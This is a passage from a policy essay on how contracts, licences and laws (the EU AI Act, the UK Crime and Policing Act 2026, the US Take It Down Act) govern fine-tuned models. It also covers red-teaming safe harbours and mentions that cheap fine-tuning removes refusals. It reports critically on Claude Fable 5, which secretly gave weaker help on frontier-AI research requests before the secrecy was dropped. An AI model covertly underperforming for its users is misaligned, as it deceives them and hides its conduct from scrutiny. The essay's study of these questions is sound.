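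This kind of deterrence affects careful people most. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". At the time, researchers were testing whether such models produced infringing images, and Midjourney dropped the clause after they complained that it discouraged their work. Anyone who publishes an uncensored model anonymously has less to fear from such a threat, and many people never see the terms that contain it. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms.

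Newman and Sawicki are more concerned about how the terms affect users with a legitimate complaint. For a substantial majority of the tools, the terms require users to bring disputes in the provider's home jurisdiction, rule out claims for negligence and cap damages. About half require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court. Fewer disputes then reach judges, which leaves the law on AI unsettled for longer. Providers can also usually change the terms whenever they like.

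Newman and Sawicki would void some one-sided terms and penalise companies that use too many of them, because a void term can still deter people. Such penalties would need careful drafting if they extended to safety rules, because a model maker unsure whether a useful guardrail clause was valid might delete it to avoid a fine.

### Differences in Europe

European law gives consumers more protection against standard terms. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. A ban on fraud is very unlikely to be unfair in this sense, but a clause that lets the supplier rewrite the contract at will might be. The directive protects people acting outside their trade, so it could cover Developer C but not a company like Developer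 A.

Suppliers may have an advantage in Europe on preemption. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a database that might be protected by neither copyright nor the EU's separate database right. It held that the EU's database directive does not prevent the owner of such an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, subject to national law. By analogy, a contract over unprotected weights might be more likely to be upheld in the EU than in New York. Suppliers would still have no contract claim against someone who agreed to nothing, and Henderson and Lemley cite a scholar with similar doubts about copyright in models under EU law.

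### What the three developers risk in court

Developer A has clearly agreed to its supplier's terms, but the supplier has little reason to sue when it can block the chatbot or close the account. A would have more reason to sue if the supplier closed its account by mistake. If its contract resembles those Newman and Sawicki studied, A might have to sue far from home and could recover little.

Developer B's position depends on where the original model came from. If B downloaded Llama from Meta's official page and clicked to agree, Meta has a contract claim, though preemption might defeat it. If B used a stranger's re-upload with no licence attached, Meta probably needs copyright in the weights to sue. B is therefore safer from a lawsuit after using the re-upload, which is a poor incentive. If B started from a model under an MIT licence, the maker has no safety clause to enforce.

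Meta's cheapest option against B would be to send the hub a takedown notice, which might get the model removed without a court case. If B contested the notice, Meta would have to decide whether to let a judge rule on whether copyright covers model weights. Losing would weaken Meta's position against every other Llama user, so it might well leave B alone.

The same law applies to Developer C, who may or may not have clicked to agree. But C publishes nothing, so there is no model to take down and probably no evidence from which Meta could learn of a breach and sue.

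## Where law already covers fine-tuned models

A statute, unlike a contract, binds developers who never agreed to it. A legislature can put duties on the person who changes a model or on the host that publishes it, or require suppliers to include certain terms in their contracts. The European Union has done some of each. Britain has created new criminal offences, and American federal law deals mostly with the images that models produce.

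### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops a model capable of many tasks and puts it on the European market. The act does not specify when a person who changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

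Take a model with eight billion weights ($N$) that its maker trained on 15 trillion tokens ($D$). The threshold is

$$\frac{6ND}{3} = 2 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{23}$$

Developer B's fine-tuning job cost a dollar or two and took $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations. The threshold is 500,000 times higher. To reach it, B would have to train the model on five trillion tokens instead of 10 million. At the speed assumed for B's 20-minute job, that would take 19 years on one H100 and cost more than $450,000 in rent.

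A developer who can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took must use a fixed figure, which is a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original carries systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it does not. Even the lower figure is about 70,000 times the number of operations in B's job. Anthropic's 2,200-hour modification of GLM-5.3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations at the same assumed speed, about a tenth of the lower figure.

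The European Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet its criterion for treating a modifier as a provider, and that the number could grow as developers spend more on modifications. Its *General FAQ* describes such cases as "exceptional circumstances".

Developer A may not count as the modifier. When a customer tunes a model through a supplier's service, the European Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor, and A's supplier keeps control of them.

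### Cheap changes with large effects

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much it changes a model's safety, since a few dozen examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The guidelines treat computing only as an indicator, and the underlying criterion includes a significant change in systemic risk. A regulator could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model meets that criterion, however little computing it took. But the FAQ ties provider status to the one-third threshold, so a developer has good reason to expect the Commission not to pursue smaller jobs. Neither document settles the question, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with authority.

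Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want a test that considers both computing power and a structured assessment of what the modification might lead to. They imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the organisation does not count as a provider, it has no duty to assess or reduce the new risks. The original maker has no such duty either, because it did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it.

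Hacker and Holweg are right about the gap, but their test would be harder for a small developer to apply. Instead of comparing two numbers, B would have to carry out a risk assessment just to learn whether the law required one. A mistake would also have serious consequences, because the provider of a model with systemic risk must run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. That is a lot to ask of one person with a rented processor. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small firms.

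Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make a model safer. If B did 500,000 times more training on the eight-billion-weight model, B would have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Publishing the model under a free and open-source licence would remove most of the documentation duty. B would still not have to check whether the model refused harmful requests, unless the Commission found that it carried systemic risk.

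### Duties that come with the finished product

The AI Act treats a model and an AI system differently. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Developer A does this by building the clinic's chatbot, and so becomes the provider of a system even though the fine-tuning itself triggers no obligations under the Act.

The resulting duties for an ordinary chatbot are light and mainly concern transparency. They include marking generated text, pictures and sound as artificial in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Marking the clinic chatbot's answers does not affect whether it refuses a dangerous request.

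The duties become much heavier if someone uses the system for a purpose that the act classes as high-risk. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates. In their reading, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if staff check every result by hand. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and show that the system meets the act's requirements, which could well involve testing a tuned model. A chatbot that books appointments is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that diagnoses patients might be. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

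A developer may also have to pay for harm after it happens. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. If courts accept this, the directive would give A a financial reason to test the chatbot. Neither its supplier's terms nor the AI Act currently does that. But the argument depends on what counts as a substantial modification, and Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to use the same definition. If courts adopted the Commission's one-third threshold, A would again not be covered.

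### The EU ban on systems that undress people

The Digital Omnibus also added a ban that can apply to even a very small modification. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

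A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and producing such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A general image editor that undresses people on request can therefore be illegal even if nobody advertised it for that. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

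The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky notes that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a firm with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €14,000.

The ban applies to systems, so it may not cover the add-ons that people share on model hubs. Suppose Developer B trains a LoRA add-on to undress people and offers it through a website where visitors upload photographs. The ban clearly covers this website, because it is a finished system with a forbidden purpose. But if B uploads only the add-on file, B has published a component that somebody else must combine with a model and software. Alexandersson (2026) makes the same distinction in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article on a Swedish blog, and considers it unclear whether sharing weights alone falls under the ban. The act's definition of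 putting something on the market also requires a commercial activity, and B might argue that a hobbyist's free upload is not one.

The maker of the image model that B started from probably did not violate the ban if the model had reasonable safeguards and could undress people only after B's training, since the ban does not cover outcomes that need significant technical modification. But an add-on takes little effort to train, so someone will have to decide how much modification is significant. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

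Developer C's position is uncertain too. Alexandersson reads the ban as covering private individuals who make such images. But the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional activity, so someone who makes these images at home might fall under national criminal law instead.

### Britain's offence on image generators

The British offence avoids the difficulty over bare weights. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which should cover both a model's weights and a separate add-on. The maximum sentence in England and Wales is five years in prison.

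Possession alone is enough, so the offence could apply to Developer C, who publishes nothing. It is also more effective against C than any supplier's terms, since the police can seize a computer. But the offence is narrow, because the person must have made or adapted the thing to create these images, or must possess or supply something that another person made for that purpose. It appears not to cover a general image model that could produce them but that nobody built or changed to do so. It also appears not to cover a text model without refusals, since the offence concerns images.

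The act protects a company that stores a user's file without knowing what it is. Once the company knows that the file is such a generator, it must promptly remove it or block access to it. A hub therefore has no duty under this offence to search for these models, but it can no longer choose whether to act on a well-founded report.

The act also has a defence for people preventing or investigating crime. According to the British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can permit suitable organisations to possess these generators to test them. A researcher who needs to study such a model therefore has a legal way to get permission, which a hub's content policy may not offer.

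The act became law on 29 April 2026, but in August the official text still listed this offence as prospective, with no start date. The same act also creates an offence covering AI tools that make intimate images and a duty to take intimate images down within 48 hours, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

### American law on images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure.

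The act covers pictures and videos, not models. Suppose someone uploads an add-on that makes sexual images of an actress and posts a sample image on its page. If the hub is a platform under the act, the actress can have the sample removed within two days. The add-on could stay, and anyone who downloaded it could make another image. The act would apply again only when somebody published that new image.

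The table compares the three laws as they stand in December 2026, except that the British entry rests on the official text in August.

| Law | The model | The host | The images | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on undressing systems | Covered in a finished system; bare weights unclear | Covered if it provides the system | Covered when someone uses a system to make them | Applies since 2 December |
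| UK offence on child-abuse image generators | Covered, including weights held privately | Must remove a generator once it knows | Left to other laws | Enacted in April; not in force in August |
| US Take It Down Act | Not covered | Must remove images on request | Covered when published | In force |

### The French referral of Hugging Face

In July 2026 France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, asked the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal content online, to look into Hugging Face (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). She acted after AI Forensics found that most of the image-editing tools it tested on the platform would undress a person on request.

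A referral does not oblige Hugging Face to do anything, and in July the EU ban did not yet apply. It does now, and it is easier to apply to the image tools than to a file of weights, because visitors use the tools in a browser as finished products. It is less clear who provides them. The Commission treats the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the company that runs the repository. By the same reasoning, the author of a Space would be responsible for it. But Hugging Face runs these tools on its own machines, so a regulator has a better argument against it than against a site that only stores files.

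The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission a second way to act against hosts. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Hugging Face was not among them. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise the Act because its strongest duties fall only on the largest platforms and it sets no fixed deadline for removing an image. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. They found manipulated images still online for only eight of the 50. In many other cases, they found an old search result, or an advert beside the politician's name for a tool that makes such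 images. They recommend that EU rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

### How European law relies on private terms

Some of the EU's rules give legal effect to what a supplier writes in its contracts. The preamble to the ban on undressing systems lists "usage restrictions", filters and refusal training among the safeguards a provider might adopt. A licence clause alone would hardly be enough, because the safeguards must demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The AI Act also requires model makers to give their acceptable-use policies to companies that build on their models, though some makers of open-source models are exempt.

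To qualify for that exemption, a maker must license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, change and redistribute it without paying. The Commission still accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target anyone. It would probably accept a ban on using the model to build weapons.

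If the Commission's wording is read literally, a ban on removing safeguards, like the guardrail clause in NVIDIA's older licences, could disqualify a model's maker from the exemption. The Commission describes the right to modify a model as free of payment "or other restrictions", and its allowance for safety terms mentions only use of the model. The exemption saves makers some paperwork and saves foreign companies the cost of a representative in the EU, but it is never available for models with systemic risk. The incentive is therefore weak, but it discourages makers from including the one kind of term that deals directly with removing refusals.

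A term can also move legal duties from a large company to a small one. Suppose an American maker clearly excludes the EU from its licence, but Developer A builds the clinic's chatbot on the model anyway and offers it in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, A becomes the provider of the whole model, even though it did none of the original training and probably lacks the information needed to document it. Similarly, someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must normally tell the new one about known failures and give it access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier will therefore include this restriction in its terms, and a developer who ignores it will have to meet the heavier duties without the supplier's help.

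### A licence term that California requires

California's AI Transparency Act goes further by dictating part of the licence contract. The act, passed in 2024, covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. If they license a system to someone else, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add that mark. If a company learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026.

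This is close to a legally required version of NVIDIA's old guardrail clause, because the supplier has to include the term and act on a known breach. A plain MIT licence contains no such term, so a supplier covered by the act would apparently need to add one. But the act protects a mark that identifies AI-generated content, not refusals. It also requires revocation only when the supplier knows about the change, and suppliers of open weights will rarely know.

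The 2025 amendment added a rule that, from 1 January 2027, a site offering model weights for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required marks. Legislators could write a similar rule for refusals, under which models would be tested on upload instead of checked for marks, but they would have to decide which requests a model must refuse.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

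The United States has also considered requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for this in January 2021. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024 but had not finished it when Trump returned to office and revoked the 2023 order. This removed the legal basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks, which rested on the 2021 order.

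Neither part of the rule would have had much effect on Developer B. If B were American, the cloud provider would not have had to fully verify B's identity, and B's training job was far too small to trigger the reporting duty. Even if the provider had verified B's passport, it would still not have known what B was training.

### What only private terms cover

Legislators have begun to take over from the suppliers in regulating sexual images of real people and of children. But none of these laws forbids Developer B to remove the refusals from a general-purpose language model with a few dollars' worth of computing, or to publish the result for anyone to download. Only a licence like Llama's or a hub's content policy might prohibit this. Anyone who later uses the model for fraud or hacking commits a crime, but B might not be criminally liable for releasing it.

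In Europe, a company selling access to a model that doesn't refuse requests would owe its customers some transparency, and it could not let them use the model to undress people in images. The company's own policy and what its suppliers allow determine whether the model explains how to attack a computer network.

The law also leaves accidental damage almost entirely to private rules. If Developer A's training makes the clinic's chatbot less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the chatbot is not a high-risk system, no provision discussed here requires anyone to test for that change before patients use the chatbot. OpenAI and Microsoft run this kind of test voluntarily.

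## Whether companies may rightly set these rules

A supplier that closes an account or blocks a tuned model exercises power over someone else's work. A company's rules are legitimate if the company has a justified claim to set them for other people. Legitimate rules can still be ineffective. Hugging Face can easily justify its ban on sexual images made without consent, but enforces it poorly. Legitimacy also differs from legality. A court might uphold a clause that lets a supplier rewrite its contract at will, and might strike down a ban on removing safeguards even if most people would think the ban reasonable.

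Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, in which a regulator is legitimate if the people it governs, and the people it claims to act for, believe it has a right to govern. It doesn't need legal authority. For example, many companies in the timber trade accept the Forest Stewardship Council's certification standards, which have no legal basis. Black says people may accept a regulator because they think it serves their interests, approve of it morally, or see it as inevitable. Developers who click "I agree" because every supplier has similar terms probably see those terms as inevitable, so their agreement is weak evidence that the terms are justified.

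Black also sorts arguments about when a regulator deserves acceptance into four groups. Constitutional arguments concern written rules and fair procedure, justice arguments concern the regulator's goals, performance arguments concern its results and expertise, and democratic arguments concern the part that affected people play in decisions. A supplier that bans malware has a good case on its goals and often on its expertise, but almost no democratic case. Its procedures may be good or bad.

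### The argument against private rules

Legal scholars developed much of this argument for social media. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, found that Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderated posts much like a legal system, with detailed rules and trained people to apply them. Users had few direct ways to hold the companies to account. In July 2016, for instance, a live video of the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile disappeared from Facebook and returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no further details.

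*Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016) proposes judging such companies by the values of the rule of law. Under this standard, users should know the rules and consent to them. The rules should be reasonably stable, apply equally to everyone and respect human rights, and the company should enforce them fairly. Contract law requires very little of this, because it treats the user as a consumer who accepted an offer.

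Applied to AI suppliers, the argument has three premises:

1. Suppliers' terms constrain developers who had no say in them.
2. Power over people who had no say is legitimate only if they consent to it, can hold whoever has it to account, or at least get a fair procedure.
3. Standard terms provide little of any of these.

If all three are true, suppliers have no justified claim to set these rules, at least in the way they do now.

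Good evidence supports the third premise. Suzor, in *The responsibilities of platforms*, reviewed the terms of 15 large social media sites and found that every one gave the owner broad, unfettered discretion. Hugging Face has similar power to take down almost any model. Newman and Sawicki found that many AI providers reserve the right to change their terms at any time and disclaim any duty to obtain meaningful consent. A developer who carefully reads and accepts the terms may therefore be working under different ones a month later.

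AI companies' terms are not unusually harsh, though. Newman and Sawicki found arbitration clauses in 51% of the AI terms they studied and bans on class actions in 47%. In an earlier survey of online contracts in other industries, the figures were 66% and 65%. The premise holds for AI suppliers mostly because it holds for nearly all online businesses.

### Customers who can leave

Suzor sums up the law's usual answer to an unhappy user as "if you don't like it, leave." This is a good reply to the first premise when leaving is easy. Developer B can switch processor rental companies within minutes, so no single cloud company has much power over B to justify.

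But developers' ability to leave also makes the cloud's rules ineffective. The harder a rule is to escape, the better it may work as regulation and the more justification it needs. Defenders of private terms therefore can't consistently say both that the terms keep the public safe and that developers are free to avoid them. Legitimacy matters most where suppliers have real power, as they do over firms that depend on the strongest closed models.

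Switching suppliers also achieves little if the next one has the same rule. Developers can avoid many safety rules by choosing a model under an MIT licence, but those who want a leading closed model will usually face a ban on building competitors, whichever supplier they choose.

Developers outside a few rich countries have even fewer choices. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions, the groups of data centres that serve cloud customers, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of them had regions with the processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A developer in a country without one can rent from abroad, but must then follow rules that a foreign company wrote and only a foreign government can change.

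### Owners who set conditions

The second premise looks too strong when applied to ordinary property. Klyman mentions that public libraries with 3D printers forbid people from printing untraceable guns or swastikas. Few people would think a library must hold a vote before making such a rule, and a private print shop could adopt the same one. If owners may set conditions on the use of their machines, a fine-tuning service may refuse to train a model on requests for malware.

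This defence is persuasive for rules about the supplier's own machines, but less so for rules about what developers do on theirs. The library doesn't tell visitors what they may print on their own printers, but Meta's licence restricts how Developer C may modify a file on C's own computer. Meta may not even own the weights in the relevant sense, since courts could well find that copyright doesn't protect them.

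Ownership normally brings responsibility as well as authority. Suzor points out that platforms reserve the right to control everything users do but deny responsibility for any of it. A supplier has a better claim to an owner's authority over tuned models if it also accepts some of the blame when one of them does harm.

### Expertise, speed and the lack of other rules

Companies also know a good deal about the risks and can act faster than legislatures. For example, OpenAI's tests of finished models can catch accidental damage that the EU's computing threshold misses. In Black's terms, this is a performance argument, and it is strong for tests of refusals.

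A company's expertise justifies only the rules that depend on it. Black notes that people may accept an organisation in one role and reject it in another. One legal scholar, for example, thinks ICANN, the body that manages internet domain names, is fit to coordinate technical matters but not to make broader policy, because few people take part in its decisions. A company that understands how fine-tuning weakens refusals is well placed to decide how to test for that damage. It has no special knowledge of what people should be free to write about politics, yet nine of the 30 policies in Klyman's survey prohibited some kind of political content.

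The last defence of company rules is that without them there may be no rule at all. No law discussed here, for example, forbids removing a general-purpose language model's refusals. When traffic lights fail, a passer-by may reasonably direct the cars, though nobody elected them. Their authority covers only that junction and lasts until the police arrive. Similarly, a gap in the law supports a supplier's setting narrow rules against serious harm, if it is ready to give up those rules once a legislature acts.

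Public rules aren't always better than private ones. Klyman describes Chinese guidance from 2024 that lists 31 risks AI services must guard against, including "subvert[ing] state power." An AI company that let users criticise the government would break an official rule, but it would have a better claim than the government to be treating them justly. Laws have an advantage over private terms mainly where the people subject to them can vote out the lawmakers.

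### Bans on building competing models

Many suppliers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train a competing model. The ban matters to small developers because a larger model's outputs are a cheap source of training examples. If Developer B asks Claude to write 20,000 sample conversations and fine-tunes an open model on them, B may breach Anthropic's terms even if the conversations are harmless.

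Companies give two reasons for these clauses. The first is commercial, since a rival could otherwise copy abilities that were expensive to develop. This is an ordinary business reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the companies' own use of other people's websites for training. Henderson and Lemley object that such terms in effect give the companies something like a copyright that no legislature granted.

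The second reason is that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. This risk is real, but the clauses address it poorly. A safety rule would depend on the developer's safeguards, whereas the usual clause bars a competitor from using the answers even if it has good safeguards and allows a non-competitor to use them even if it has none.

All four defences of private rules are weaker for this clause. Customers can't easily find a leading supplier without it. It governs answers that have already left the supplier's machines, and deciding who may enter a market doesn't require expertise in AI safety. The clause also fills no gap in the law, because many countries already balance the interests of inventors and rivals through competition and copyright law.

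### Anthropic's limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic went further and released a model with such a restriction built in. The model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a passage from Fable's 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. According to the passage, Fable would, without users knowing, give weaker help with requests about "frontier LLM development," such as designing AI chips or the systems that train the largest models.

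Anthropic named several ways it might make its own model less useful to certain customers, including altering the user's request and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company set the limits because it worried that Claude would speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks and who might lack matching safeguards. It was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also work against "the actors most willing to violate these terms."

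Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected fierce reactions from several well-known researchers. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called the secrecy "appalling." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* adds that critics feared for academics who test models or study AI in the public interest.

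Anthropic gave way within two days. It apologised and said Fable would visibly hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Developers who send requests through software would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it for weaknesses. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

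Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that attackers can learn from a visible safeguard which requests get through, so the company has to block many more requests to compensate. By Anthropic's estimate, the hidden limits would have affected about 300 of every million requests. Even if visible limits affected ten times as many, or 3,000, Mowshowitz would prefer them, because with hidden limits a much larger number of people would suspect sabotage whenever an answer disappointed them.

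Visible limits are also better because someone who knows about a restriction can rephrase the request, complain, or switch to another model. Secrecy removes these options, and so undermines the best defence of private terms, which is that unhappy customers can leave.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Mowshowitz considers this reasonable, since a company may have both commercial and safety reasons not to help rivals build frontier models. Declining to help is easier to justify than forbidding people to do the work by other means. But Howard's objection still applies to the visible version. Anthropic exempts its own researchers from the limit, presumably because it believes its safeguards are better than other companies'. That may be true, but Anthropic both wrote the rule and judges whether it deserves the exemption.

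The limits should rarely affect small developers, because Anthropic aims them at frontier development and expects most AI research to be unaffected. Fine-tuning a model for a dollar or two is far from the frontier. False alarms are still possible. A reader commenting on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* complained that Fable had flagged a question about an obscure AI paper from 2012.

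Lambert lost more trust over the secrecy than over the restriction, and suggests giving academics and non-profit researchers access without these safeguards once the company has checked who they are. Anthropic already has a similar programme that relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted users, and plans the same for cybersecurity, according to the system card for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1.

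The episode suggests that public pressure can sometimes hold a company to account. Klonick lists media coverage among the influences that lead platforms to revise their rules. But the people who persuaded Anthropic had large audiences and were complaining about a model the whole industry was watching. A small developer has no such audience when a service wrongly rejects its training file.

### Researchers who break the rules to test a model

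Safety researchers often have to ask a model for forbidden answers to test whether it will give them. This can break the supplier's terms, and the supplier can close the researcher's account in response. Klyman warns that strict enforcement can keep researchers out. Strict enforcement also gives companies a way to silence people who find faults in their products. Even if a company never does this, researchers whose work depends on access can't be sure it won't.

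In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and reports problems responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one). Since criminals could pose as researchers, universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants under the proposal, so that companies don't choose their own critics. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

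The proposal has had limited success. OpenAI, for example, still bans unsolicited safety testing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for such research under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because it found that the obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms rather than the Act. In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, protection for the people who submit them, and a way to send each report to every company whose models might share the flaw.

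A safe harbour would require suppliers to tolerate some requests that look just like attacks, but it would address an unusually clear conflict of interest. Henderson and Lemley count the chilling of good-faith research among the reasons courts should perhaps not enforce many AI terms. A court's refusal would protect a researcher from a lawsuit but would not restore a closed account, so the technical safe harbour is probably more useful.

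### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with a far more powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, which had a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep military contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

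Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The argument against private terms hardly applies to the department. It had lawyers, negotiated its own contract and could buy elsewhere, as its almost immediate agreement with OpenAI showed. Its best complaint was that elected governments should decide how to use the armed forces within the law, and a supplier should not have a veto. But a company that declines to sell something has no veto if its competitors will sell it. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the government applied the supply-chain label, which threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers.

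Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, also by Lambert, concludes that no private company will keep sole control of such a powerful technology, and that governments will want AI either under their own control or open to everyone. Events in June gave this some support. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, three days after their release, following an export-control directive from the US government. The government later lifted the controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticizes the government for having no set process for approving such models, so governments, like companies, can evidently lack fair procedures.

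Developer A has far less bargaining power than the department. Suppose the clinic's chatbot earns its supplier $2,400 a year (an invented figure). The defence agreement could have brought in an average of $100 million a year, about 40,000 times as much. If A thinks the supplier's rule on medical advice is wrong for a clinic staffed by nurses, A can accept the rule or leave, and leaving would barely affect the supplier.

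Black gives an example of a regulator making concessions to organizations whose help it needed. To get the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards against money laundering, the Financial Action Task Force had to stop blacklisting countries that did not comply. A small developer has no help to offer, so the first premise, that developers have no say in the terms, is truest of those with the least money.

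### Remedies

Giving users a vote would be the most direct answer to the first premise, and Facebook tried it. From 2009, a vote on its terms would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Suzor recounts a 2012 vote in which 668,872 people took part and 88% opposed the proposed changes to the terms. Facebook had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed roughly 300 million voters. The company made the changes and abandoned binding votes. The threshold was unrealistically high, but one low enough to make this vote binding would have let a tiny minority decide for everyone else.

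Notice and appeal are more practical. A supplier would explain each rejection and have a person reconsider it on request. This addresses the third premise by giving developers a fairer procedure, and it would most help honest customers whom automated screens wrongly flag. Developers would also need to know who made the decision. Under what Black calls the problem of many hands, it is hard to blame whoever wrote a rule for how someone else enforces it, or to blame the enforcer for a rule it didn't write. If Hugging Face removed Developer B's model because of Meta's licence, each company could refer B to the other. An appeal also doesn't give B any say in the rule itself.

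Published counts of enforcement actions are also relevant to the third premise, because nobody can hold a company to account for decisions they can't see. But any count of wrongful rejections relies on the supplier's own judgment of which rejections were mistakes.

Outside auditors could check that judgment, and would be especially useful for testing the claim that companies deserve deference because they understand the risks. They could also examine a safeguard in confidence. In the Fable dispute, for example, an auditor could have measured how often the limits affected ordinary research without telling attackers how to avoid them. An audit would be of little use if the company could choose a lenient auditor and hide a bad result.

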